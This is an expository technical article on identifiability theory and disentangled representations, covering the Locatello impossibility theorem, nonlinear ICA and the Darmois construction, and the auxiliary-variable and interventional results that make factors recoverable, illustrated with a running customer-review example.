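# Identifiability theory and claims that large models learn disentangled concepts

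## What concepts, disentanglement and identifiability mean

A neural network turns each input into vectors, layer by layer, and computes its output from them. Identifiability theory, which machine learning adopted from statistics, concerns how much of the content of those vectors is determined by the training data and objective, and how much could differ in another network that performs just as well. The theory is relevant to a recent claim that larger networks keep concepts such as sentiment or tense further apart in their vectors than smaller ones do.

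Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models of up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found that neurons that recur across independently trained models became more selective as model size grew, while the rest stayed less selective. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that in models that learn from labelled concepts, representations become more disentangled as training compute grows. The two groups measured different things, and judging either result requires knowing what would make such a claim true and how to check whether it is.

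Monitoring a model for a concept, steering its output towards one, and removing a piece of knowledge from it all require separate access to the concept or knowledge involved. Without that access, a monitor reacts to the wrong property, steering causes unintended changes, and removal damages other knowledge.

### A worked example

A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer. A concept is a property of the input, treated as a variable. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines it as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, such as gender, profession or speaker identity. Older work, mostly on images, uses the term "factors" and models each observation as generated from randomly drawn values of a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour.

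Suppose a network processes customer reviews and represents each one with two coordinates. Let s be sentiment, with 1 for positive and −1 for negative, and let f be formality, with 1 for formal and −1 for informal. In the simplest case the representation is (s, f), so a courteous letter of thanks is at (1, 1), "loved it lol" at (1, −1), a solicitor's complaint at (−1, 1) and an angry text message at (−1, −1). Suppose also that the four kinds of review are equally common, and that later layers take sentiment from the first coordinate and formality from the second.

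This representation is disentangled because each concept has its own part of the vector, where one can read or change it without affecting the other. Researchers wanted this property well before large language models existed. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) recommended disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information about the data as is practical. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found no widely accepted formal definition of disentanglement, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) still reports none.

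Entanglement is the failure of disentanglement, so the word is ambiguous too. It can refer to at least five failures: mixed coordinates, statistical dependence, geometric overlap, shared neurons, and side effects of intervention. Small changes to the example produce each of them, often without the others.

### Five senses of entanglement

**Mixed coordinates.** If the representation is (s + f, s − f) instead, the letter of thanks moves to (2, 0), "loved it lol" to (0, 2), the solicitor's complaint to (0, −2) and the angry message to (−2, 0). A text whose first coordinate is 0 could now be either informal praise or a formal complaint. Each coordinate mixes both concepts, but no information is lost, because s is half the sum of the coordinates and f is half their difference. Changing the sentiment moves the vector along (1, 1) and changing the formality moves it along (1, −1), and these directions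 are at right angles.

Whether this counts as a defect depends on the definition of disentanglement. Much of the older literature scores a representation on three properties, which *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* sets out: modularity (each coordinate captures at most one factor), compactness (each factor is captured by a single coordinate) and explicitness (the representation keeps all the information about the factors). The mixed version fails on modularity and compactness but passes on explicitness. It would count as disentangled under the definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), which uses the example of a small grid world where an object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces that each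 respond to only one of these kinds of change, and the subspaces need not align with the coordinate axes. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) does not require alignment either, only that the representation encode the factors orthogonally. This more permissive view seems right where any linear readout will do, because a score that drops when the axes are rotated partly measures the choice of axes, while a linear readout recovers s and f equally well from both versions.

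**Statistical dependence.** The coordinates (s, f) from the earlier example can become statistically dependent when only the reviews change. Suppose that of 100 reviews, 45 are positive and formal, 45 are negative and informal, 5 are positive and informal, and 5 are negative and formal. The two concepts now have a correlation of 0.8, and learning that a review is positive raises the chance that it is formal from 50% to 90%. The coordinates are still unmixed, the concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are still orthogonal, and one can still turn a complaint into praise without altering its formality. The dependence comes from the reviews rather than the network.

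Real concepts are often correlated. In *Style is NOT a single variable*, Kang and Hovy (2019) examined 15 styles of text, including sentiment and formality, and found that some were highly dependent on each other in human writing. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated across a population, although we can imagine one changing without the other. Under the causal definition in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), variables are disentangled if we can change them independently, so correlated variables can still be disentangled.

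Trying to remove the dependence can make matters worse. Suppose an analyst assigns 2s − f to sentiment and 2f − s to formality. At a correlation of 0.8 these two quantities are exactly uncorrelated, since their covariance is 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0. But each now mixes both concepts, and turning a complaint into praise raises the sentiment part by 4 and lowers the formality part by 2. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, worked out what this costs in a two-dimensional linear problem with noise, where the factors also had a correlation of 0.8:

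| Requirement on the two parts | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary regression) | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent of each other | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent among inputs with the same value of a factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The conditional requirement in the bottom row is the sensible one for correlated concepts. The plain representation (s, f) meets it because the first coordinate never varies among positive reviews, so it cannot depend on the second. A raw measure of dependence reflects the choice of texts as well as the model, which matters when comparing models of different sizes.

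**Geometric overlap.** A concept direction is a vector along which one reads or changes a concept. In the example with equally common reviews, sentiment and formality are independent, but their directions can still overlap. If sentiment keeps the direction (1, 0) and formality has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the representation is (s + 0.6f, 0.8f), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Reading sentiment by taking the inner product with (1, 0) then gives 1.6 for formal praise and 0.4 for informal praise, when both should give 1. These errors of +0.6 and -0.6 are examples of interference, which is a mistake in reading one concept caused by its overlap with another.

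A better reader here is the inner product with (1, −0.75), which gives s exactly because the second coordinate cancels the contribution of formality. So the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the representation, and overlap between directions does not by itself show that information is hard to separate. The correction works because there are as many dimensions as concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions, a condition it calls superposition. Linear readers cannot then be exact for every concept, and the interference between concepts must be tolerated or filtered out with nonlinear functions.

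**Shared neurons.** Shared neurons differ from mixed coordinates because not every coordinate is a neuron. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture makes special, typically because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) has no such coordinates. One could multiply this vector by an invertible matrix, build the inverse into the weights that follow, and have the same model with different axes. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the residual stream's "neurons" respond to one concept or several.

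In the example, a neuron in the next layer can respond to both concepts even though its input keeps them in separate coordinates. Suppose it takes the unmixed vector (s, f), computes s + f + 1 and sets negative results to zero. Its activation is 3 for formal praise, 1 for informal praise, 1 for a formal complaint and 0 for an informal complaint. A neuron that receives the mixed vector (s + f, s − f) can still respond only to sentiment. If it takes half the sum of the coordinates and sets negative results to zero, its activation is 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. The finding of Dravid and colleagues concerns this sense of entanglement, and it covers only a minority of neurons. The recurring neurons grow in number with model size but make up a shrinking share of the total.

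**Side effects of intervention.** Suppose the representation is again (s, f), with equally common reviews and orthogonal directions. Adding (2, 0) to the vector for the solicitor's complaint moves it from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), the position for formal praise. If later layers compute the formality of the reply as the second coordinate plus half the first, this intervention on sentiment also raises formality from 0.5 to 1.5. An intervention on formality, however, leaves sentiment unchanged. This side effect can't be detected from the representation or the reviews, because it depends on how later layers use the vector.

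Experiments on real models show the same asymmetry. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), steering a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters towards toxic summaries also made their sentiment more negative, whereas steering sentiment did not significantly alter toxicity. The cosine between two directions cannot express this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. It also predicts side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of five alternatives reached 23%.

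A feature that correlates with only one concept can still affect others when it is steered. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and used them to analyse two language models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Most of the resulting features tracked a single concept, but steering one of them often changed several. The sentences came from an artificial grammar and covered only four concepts, so the study does not show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

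Removing a concept is also difficult because "its own part of the representation" may not be unique. Naowarat and colleagues used two methods to locate gender in the representations of BERT, an older language model. Each method found a different subspace, and a classifier could recover gender from either one as well as from the full vector. Deleting the subspace found with an ordinary linear classifier left substantial information about gender elsewhere in the representation.

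### Identifiability and inductive bias

The discussion so far took the representation as given. Suppose instead that one network has learned (s, f) and another has learned (s + f, s − f), and that the second network's next layer undoes the mixing. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so no amount of further data of the same kind could determine whether the coordinates "should" be mixed.

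A quantity is identifiable if all models that fit the observed distribution equally well agree on it, up to a stated ambiguity. One such ambiguity is linear equivalence, where one representation is an invertible matrix times the other. The representations (s, f), (s + f, s − f) and the overlapping version (s + 0.6f, 0.8f) are all linearly equivalent, so a linear function can recover sentiment exactly from any of them. But the angle between the concept directions is 90 degrees in the first two and 53 degrees in the third. If theory guarantees a representation only up to linear equivalence, it guarantees neither the angles nor the coordinates, and a trend in either needs some other explanation.

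*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. Let r and r′ be the representations from any two training runs that both reach the lowest possible expected loss. Statistical identifiability requires that some allowed transformation g brings r′ within a tolerance ε of r. Structural identifiability requires that some allowed g brings r within ε of the true factors u. The allowed transformations might be all invertible linear maps, or only rotations, reflections and shifts, or only reorderings of the coordinates with changes of sign.

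Runs can therefore agree on a representation that doesn't match the true factors. If every run produced (s + f, s − f), the representation would be statistically identifiable in the strictest of these versions, because the runs would match without any transformation. But no reordering or change of sign would turn it into sentiment and formality. Evidence that large models converge on the same representation supports a statistical claim, and concluding that they recover the true factors requires assumptions about how the data arose.

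When many solutions fit equally well, inductive bias steers training towards some of them. An inductive bias can come from anything in the architecture, the objective or the optimiser that favours some of these solutions over others. Higgins and colleagues give the example of convolutional networks, whose architecture builds in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across an image. Such a bias helps only if it suits the data. Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible without inductive biases on both the models and the data.

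## Why unlabelled data do not determine the underlying factors

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues extends older results on a simpler problem, recovering independent signals from recordings that mix them. At a crowded party, for example, every microphone picks up several conversations, and the task is to reconstruct each voice from the recordings alone. The usual statistical approach, independent component analysis (ICA), works when the mixing is linear but fails when the mixing can take any form, for a reason that also applies to neural networks.

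### Linear mixing

Suppose d hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) vary independently, and we observe x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. We want to recover the factors from many samples of x. Multiplying a factor by a nonzero constant and dividing the matching column of A by the same constant leaves x unchanged, and so does reordering the factors and the columns of A together. At best, the data determine the factors up to order, scale and sign.

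Gaussian factors leave much more undetermined. The joint distribution of two independent Gaussian variables with the same variance is unchanged by rotation, so (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussian variables with that variance. No amount of data could show which pair is the original. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also point out that means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, and that n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of A.

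Other distributions lack this symmetry. In the customer review example, with all four kinds equally common, the coordinates of the mixed version (s + f, s − f) are uncorrelated but not independent, because the second is always 0 when the first is 2 or −2. An analyst who looks for independent coordinates can therefore reject the mixed version and keep (s, f).

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that this works in general for factors with smooth densities. In two dimensions it needs only one equation. Rescaling the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance reduces the unknown matrix to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Suppose the analyst finds independent coordinates y₁ and y₂ that differ from the true factors by a rotation through an angle θ. Independence means that the logarithm of their joint density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so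 its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the densities of the true factors, this gives

sin θ cos θ [(log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

Either θ is a multiple of 90°, which only swaps the factors or changes their signs, or the two second derivatives are equal at every pair of points. In the second case, since z₁ and z₂ vary freely, both derivatives must be the same constant, and only a Gaussian density has a logarithm with a constant second derivative. Linear ICA therefore recovers the factors as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

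### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

Linear mixing is a poor model of images or text. Moving an object across a picture, for example, does not change the pixels in proportion to the distance. The natural generalisation is x = m(z), where m can be any smooth, invertible function. This adds another ambiguity, because stretching each factor separately keeps the factors independent. That ambiguity is harmless by itself, but allowing nonlinear functions also introduces a much worse one.

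In the early 1950s the mathematician Georges Darmois found a way to turn any two continuous variables into independent ones. His method first replaces x₁ with its percentile rank, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), which is uniform between 0 and 1. It then replaces x₂ with its percentile rank among observations with the same value of x₁, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). Percentile ranks are uniform within any group, so y₂ has the same distribution whatever the value of x₁, which makes it independent of y₁. With more variables, it ranks x₃ among observations that share both x₁ and x₂, and so on.

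The resulting coordinates need not be the original factors. Let z₁ now be a graded score for sentiment and z₂ a graded score for formality, each independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose we observe x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. When z₁ + z₂ is at most 1, the construction gives

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂).

A review with scores (0.2, 0.2) gets the new coordinates (y₁, y₂) = (0.08, 0.5). Raising only its formality score, from 0.2 to 0.6, changes both coordinates, to (0.32, 0.25). Yet y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform, like the true factors. The mixing in this example is linear, so linear ICA would have recovered sentiment and formality. The ambiguity appears because the analyst also allows nonlinear unmixing.

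The construction also works after any initial transformation of the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can take almost any function of x₁ and x₂ as the first component and construct a second component independent of it. One can also reshape the distributions of both components to match those of the true factors. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, add that the construction produces independent coordinates even when the true factors were dependent. So if a network's learned coordinates are independent, that is not evidence that they match the true factors.

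Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised these results in 1999. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits them with two general methods for constructing false solutions, the Darmois construction and transformations that rearrange the factors without changing their distribution. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, concludes that the unrestricted nonlinear model is "never identifiable", because the Darmois construction always provides one solution and the transformations turn it into infinitely many.

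### The theorem and its proof

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used a distribution-preserving transformation to prove a result about disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 concerns d > 1 factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), meaning that the factors are continuous and independent. For any such distribution P there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

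- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every possible value u

The first property means that every new factor depends on every old one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The second means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

The proof constructs f in five steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile rank, which gives independent uniform variables.
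2. Apply the inverse of the standard normal distribution function to each one, which gives independent standard Gaussian variables.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The result is again a vector of independent standard Gaussians.
4. Convert each Gaussian variable back to a uniform one.
5. Convert each uniform variable back to the original distribution of that factor.

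Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 act on each coordinate separately and preserve order, so all the mixing happens in step 3. By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by positive numbers, so it is nonzero wherever Aᵢⱼ is. There are infinitely many suitable matrices, and each gives a different f.

In two dimensions a rotation by 45 degrees will do. It turns the Gaussian scores (w₁, w₂) into ((w₁ − w₂)/√2, (w₁ + w₂)/√2). If sentiment and formality are uniform between 0 and 1, steps 1 and 5 change nothing, and the calculation for five reviews is as follows:

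| Review | Sentiment, formality | Gaussian scores | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive, informal | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.28, −1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.965, 0.5 |
| Very positive, middling formality | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Very positive, formal | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.5, 0.965 |
| Neutral, middling formality | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
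| Very negative, middling formality | 0.1, 0.5 | −1.28, 0 | −0.91, −0.91 | 0.18, 0.18 |

The first three reviews differ only in formality, but both new factors change from row to row. The conversion to Gaussian variables is necessary because rotating the uniform scores directly would turn their square into a diamond, and linear ICA exploits this kind of visible change. A Gaussian cloud looks the same after the rotation, so the rotation leaves no trace once steps 4 and 5 have restored the square.

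We can now describe two models of how reviews are generated. Model A draws a sentiment and a formality and writes a review with those scores. Model B draws two new factors from the same uniform distribution, uses the inverse of f to turn them into a sentiment and a formality, and then writes the review as Model A does. Every possible review has the same probability under both models. But a representation consisting of sentiment and formality is disentangled with respect to Model A and entangled with respect to Model B. A learner that sees only reviews cannot tell which model produced them, so any representation it learns will be entangled with respect to at least one model.

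Nothing in the mathematics makes Model B more contrived than Model A. Its first factor runs from formal complaints to informal praise, and its second from informal complaints to formal praise. Both are intelligible properties of a review, and if we treat them as the basic factors, sentiment and formality become the mixtures. To prefer Model A, we need information from outside the distribution of reviews, such as the fact that a writer can change the formality of a complaint without withdrawing it.

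### What the theorem assumes

The argument assumes that the factors are independent, that their mixing is unrestricted, that the learner sees only the distribution of observations, and that there is no reason to prefer one well-fitting model over another. Dropping some of these assumptions restores identifiability, but dropping independence does not.

Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, although they expected a similar result for dependent ones. The Darmois construction suggests a way to get that result. It turns the dependent factors into independent uniform variables, to which the Gaussian rotation can be applied. Reversing the construction then gives new factors that have the same dependent distribution but in general mix the old ones. Gresele and colleagues note that for independent samples, no fixed assumption about the joint distribution of the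 factors is enough to identify them, so correlations among real concepts do not remove the problem.

The theorem requires continuous factors, but many concepts in language are closer to categories. Suppose reviews vary in sentiment s and formality f, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The product sf is 1 for formal praise and informal complaints and −1 for the other two kinds of review. It is independent of s, so (s, sf) has the same distribution as (s, f) and is a rival description of the reviews. But if 70% of reviews are positive and 60% are formal, independently, the four kinds make up 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%. If we can recognise the four kinds, only one pair of independent binary factors describes them. This exception is fragile, since real texts also differ in many other ways, but it shows that the theorem does not automatically cover categorical concepts.

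Restricting the mixing is more promising. Linear mixing is sufficient, as shown above, but too restrictive for most data. It is hard to find a restriction that is realistic but still excludes the false solutions. Suppose we require that small changes in different factors always move the observation in perpendicular directions and by the same amount everywhere. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that only linear functions (with a possible shift) satisfy this, so it is also too restrictive. Gresele and colleagues keep the perpendicular directions but let the amounts vary. Their condition excludes the solutions from the Darmois construction, but according to Forré nobody has shown that it identifies the factors on its own. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that independent factors are identifiable without any further observations, under assumptions about how sparsely the factors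 influence the data.

The learner may also have more information than independent samples provide. In a time series, each factor must be independent of the others' past, present and future values, so a false solution whose factors are independent at one moment can fail across time. A label, or any other observed variable that changes the distribution of the factors, can also help rule out false solutions. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples were enough to help in practice on seven image data sets.

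The last premise is that the learner has no preference among models that fit equally well. Real learners have such preferences, called inductive biases. A bias towards simple functions might lead a network to Model A if the function that generates reviews is simpler when expressed in terms of sentiment and formality. But the data are the same under both models, so this network would also choose Model A if Model B were true. This is why Locatello and colleagues require a suitable bias in the data as well as in the learner.

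### The experiment of 2019

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the leading unsupervised methods of the time had suitable biases in practice. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image into a few numbers and another (the decoder) reconstructs the image from them. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number, and training pushes the numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that assuming Gaussian factors brings back even the rotation problem of linear models.

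The methods added different penalties in the hope of separating the factors. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limited how much information could pass through the encoder. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalised statistical dependence between coordinates, and the two versions of DIP-VAE pushed the covariances between coordinates towards zero. All the methods used the same convolutional architecture with ten coordinates. The researchers ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven image data sets, producing more than 12,000 models. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, which do not always agree. Computing the scores required the true factors, but training did not use them.

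On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. These percentages varied widely between data sets. For the BetaVAE score, one of the measures, method and strength together explained 4% of the variance on images of cars (Cars3D) and 93% on a data set with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background (Scream-dSprites). The percentages also depend on the range of penalty strengths the researchers tried.

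Without labels, there was no reliable way to pick out the good runs. Quantities computed from images alone, such as reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement scores. The researchers also used labels to choose a method and penalty strength, then applied them with a new seed. On the same data set and measure, this did at least as well as a random choice of model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well. In a longer version of the study, with an eighth data set and more than 14,000 models, the corresponding figures were 81.9%, 59.6% and 52.7%.

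Most of the methods produced uncorrelated coordinates when the encoder's output included its random noise. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the coordinates of the mean were often correlated. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty increased this correlation. The methods therefore often failed to make the coordinates of the usual representation independent, which is a separate problem from whether independent coordinates would match the underlying factors.

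These results are now mainly of historical interest. The study used mostly synthetic images with a small number of independent factors, and it did not vary the architecture or size of the networks. Its evidence concerns a family of small image models from 2019 and has no direct bearing on whether larger language models separate concepts better. It does show that the ambiguity in the theorem can have practical consequences. With the data, architecture and objective fixed, changing the seed could make a large difference to how well a model separated the factors.

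### What follows for trained networks

The theorem implies that more unlabelled data cannot solve the problem by itself. More data can help a learner rule out models that fit badly, but not choose between models that fit perfectly. Models A and B assign the same probability to every review, so even a trillion reviews would not favour either one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the nearest examples converges to the right answer as data accumulate.

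The same reasoning applies to other kinds of scale if their only effect is a better fit. A network with more parameters can represent more functions, including more of the rotated solutions, and extra compute brings training closer to an optimum that many solutions share. So when a study finds that concepts become more separate as models grow, a better fit cannot fully explain the result. Size may have changed the inductive bias, or the training data may have contained information that the theorem assumes is absent, such as labels.

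The theorem leaves open whether trained networks are disentangled. It shows that for every disentangled solution there are entangled ones that fit the data equally well. The disentangled solution is therefore still among the best-fitting ones, and a network may well arrive at it. The theorem rules out a method that is certain to find the true factors for every possible data source without labels or suitable biases. If researchers choose a set of concepts, label some texts and find that a network represents those concepts separately, the theorem gives no reason to doubt the result.

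The main reply to the theorem is that real data and real optimisers are not arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues accept this in their commentary, where they write that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors. But their experiment gives little support to the idea that the methods of 2019 had the necessary biases, because the choice of seed still mattered when a bias that reliably selected one solution should have made it unimportant.

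To turn the possibility into an argument, one would have to identify the bias that favours the true factors over rotated versions of them. Agreement between training runs would not be enough, because every run could learn the factors of Model B. One would therefore also need labels, or interventions on the process that generates the data, as evidence of what the true factors are. To support a claim about scale, one would also have to show that the bias becomes stronger, or fits the data better, as the model, the training set or the compute grows.

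## Which added assumptions or labels make the factors recoverable

Most positive results avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming the learner observes additional information, such as a related variable, a second version of the same input, or a label. Others restrict the function that mixes the factors to produce the data.

### An observed variable that shifts the factors

Suppose each review comes with the name of the website that published it, and sentiment and formality vary more widely on some sites than on others. The site is then an auxiliary variable u. It changes the distribution of the factors z but not the way they produce the observation x. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, used such a variable to build the identifiable VAE. Where an ordinary variational autoencoder gives the n factors a fixed distribution, theirs depends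 on u:

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)]

Each factor has k functions Tᵢⱼ, which determine how its distribution can change. For a Gaussian factor, z and z² allow the mean and the variance to change. The numbers λᵢⱼ(u) set the amount of change at each value of u, Qᵢ is the part that stays fixed, and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula is a product over factors, the factors are independent given u. They can still be correlated across the whole dataset, for instance if one site attracts reviews that are both more positive and more formal.

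The main theorem requires nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the nk vectors λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. For two factors (n = 2), that means three suitable values of u if only the variances change (k = 1) and five if the means change too (k = 2). The mixing must also be one-to-one, so that different factor values never give the same noise-free observation.

The proof compares the sites with one another. Apart from noise, the probability density of a review is the density of its factors multiplied by a term for how the mixing stretches space. That term is the same on every site, so it cancels when we compare two sites. Suppose both factors are Gaussian with mean 0, and their variances are (1, 1) on site A, (1/3, 1) on site B and (1, 1/3) on site C. Then

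log p(x | B) − log p(x | A) = −z₁² + constant

log p(x | C) − log p(x | A) = −z₂² + constant.

The left-hand sides depend only on the distribution of the data, so they are the same for all models that fit perfectly. The variances are unknown, however, and with other variances each comparison would give an unknown weighted sum of z₁² and z₂². In general, the factors z and z̃ of two models that fit equally well satisfy T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector, so the remaining mixing is linear rather than arbitrarily nonlinear.

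Given some smoothness, two further theorems reduce A to a reordering if each factor has at least two functions T or a single one that both rises and falls. Only the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each then remain ambiguous. In the example with squares, z̃₁² cannot equal z₁² + z₂² plus a constant, because z̃₁² has zero slope all along the line z̃₁ = 0, while z₁² + z₂² has zero slope only at the origin. Gaussian factors are an exception when only their means change, because one can rotate the factors and their means together without changing the data. Sites that differ only in average sentiment and average formality therefore determine the factors only up to a linear map.

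Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, had already applied this idea with an ordinary classifier. They cut a time series into segments, train a network to tell which segment each data point came from, and take its last hidden layer as the representation. An optimal classifier has to compute the log-density differences shown above. So if there is one function T per factor and at least n + 1 segments that differ enough, the last layer equals those functions of the factors up to an invertible linear map, which linear ICA can remove.

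Class labels can serve the same purpose as time segments. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that each class has a centre on a sphere and that the factors of its members scatter evenly around it. They prove that standard classification training then recovers the factors up to a linear map, provided there are enough classes and they are sufficiently spread out. The remaining linear ambiguity is unsurprising because the class changes only the centre of the distribution, as in the Gaussian exception.

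All these theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. In simulations with five factors and 40 segments, Khemakhem and colleagues found that the identifiable VAE's factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three other autoencoders failed to recover them. They also built a data set in which one observed coordinate was enough to tell the segments apart. Time-contrastive learning classified these segments accurately without unmixing the factors. High accuracy on the training task is therefore weak evidence of recovery, even when the theorem would apply with unlimited data and perfect training.

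### Pairs and changes that involve few factors

A learner can also compare two versions of the same input. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) considers pairs of observations that differ in exactly k of the d factors. The learner is given k but not which factors changed. The theorem assumes continuous, independent factors and smooth, invertible mixing. It also requires that, for every factor i, there is some chance that i is the only factor that stays fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Formally, P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0, where S and S′ are the sets of factors that stay fixed in each pair. If tense and formality always changed together, for example, no comparison could separate them. Under these conditions, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

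This is enough to reject the rotated Model B of the previous section. Suppose an editor rewrites some reviews to change only their formality and others to change only their sentiment, so that k = 1. When only formality changes, both of Model B's factors change, which contradicts the requirement that one stay fixed. Locatello and colleagues estimated k from the data and reliably learned disentangled representations in experiments with more than 15,000 models on five image data sets. They could also select good models without labels, which had not been possible in the 2019 experiments with single images.

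*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) uses sequences in which each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or outside actions. In its example, a video shows a tree, a robot and a ball, and a remote control directly moves only the robot. If a representation mixed the three positions, the control would appear to affect several coordinates. So among models that fit equally well, the method chooses the one with the fewest dependencies.

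For this to work, the connections must single out each factor. Three actions are enough for three factors if each action affects a different pair, because each factor is then the only one that some two actions share. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which factors an action affects. The result covers Gaussian factors when only their means change, a case in which the identifiable VAE recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture. In simulations with ten factors, most competing methods also recovered the factors only up to a linear map, and a suitable preference for few connections improved on this. The preference usually helped even when the data violated one of the theorem's assumptions, though by less, which suggests that some of them aren't strictly necessary.

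### Interventions on factors that influence each other

The results so far assume that the factors are independent, at least given the auxiliary variable or the past. But concepts can cause one another. Anger, for example, may make a customer write less formally. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover both the factors and the causal relations between them, usually from several data sets in which someone has intervened on a factor. A perfect intervention disconnects the factor from its causes, for example by setting the formality of each review at random.

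von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that two different perfect interventions on each factor are sufficient for any number of factors, whatever the causal relations, as long as the mixing is smooth and invertible and the number of factors is known. With only two factors, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, barring finely tuned coincidences. A separate transformation of each factor remains ambiguous, as does any reordering that preserves the causal graph. The learner need not know which factor each intervention targets. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) shows that it need not even know which two data sets share a target. If the mixing and the causal relations are both linear, one perfect intervention per factor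 is sufficient, according to *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022).

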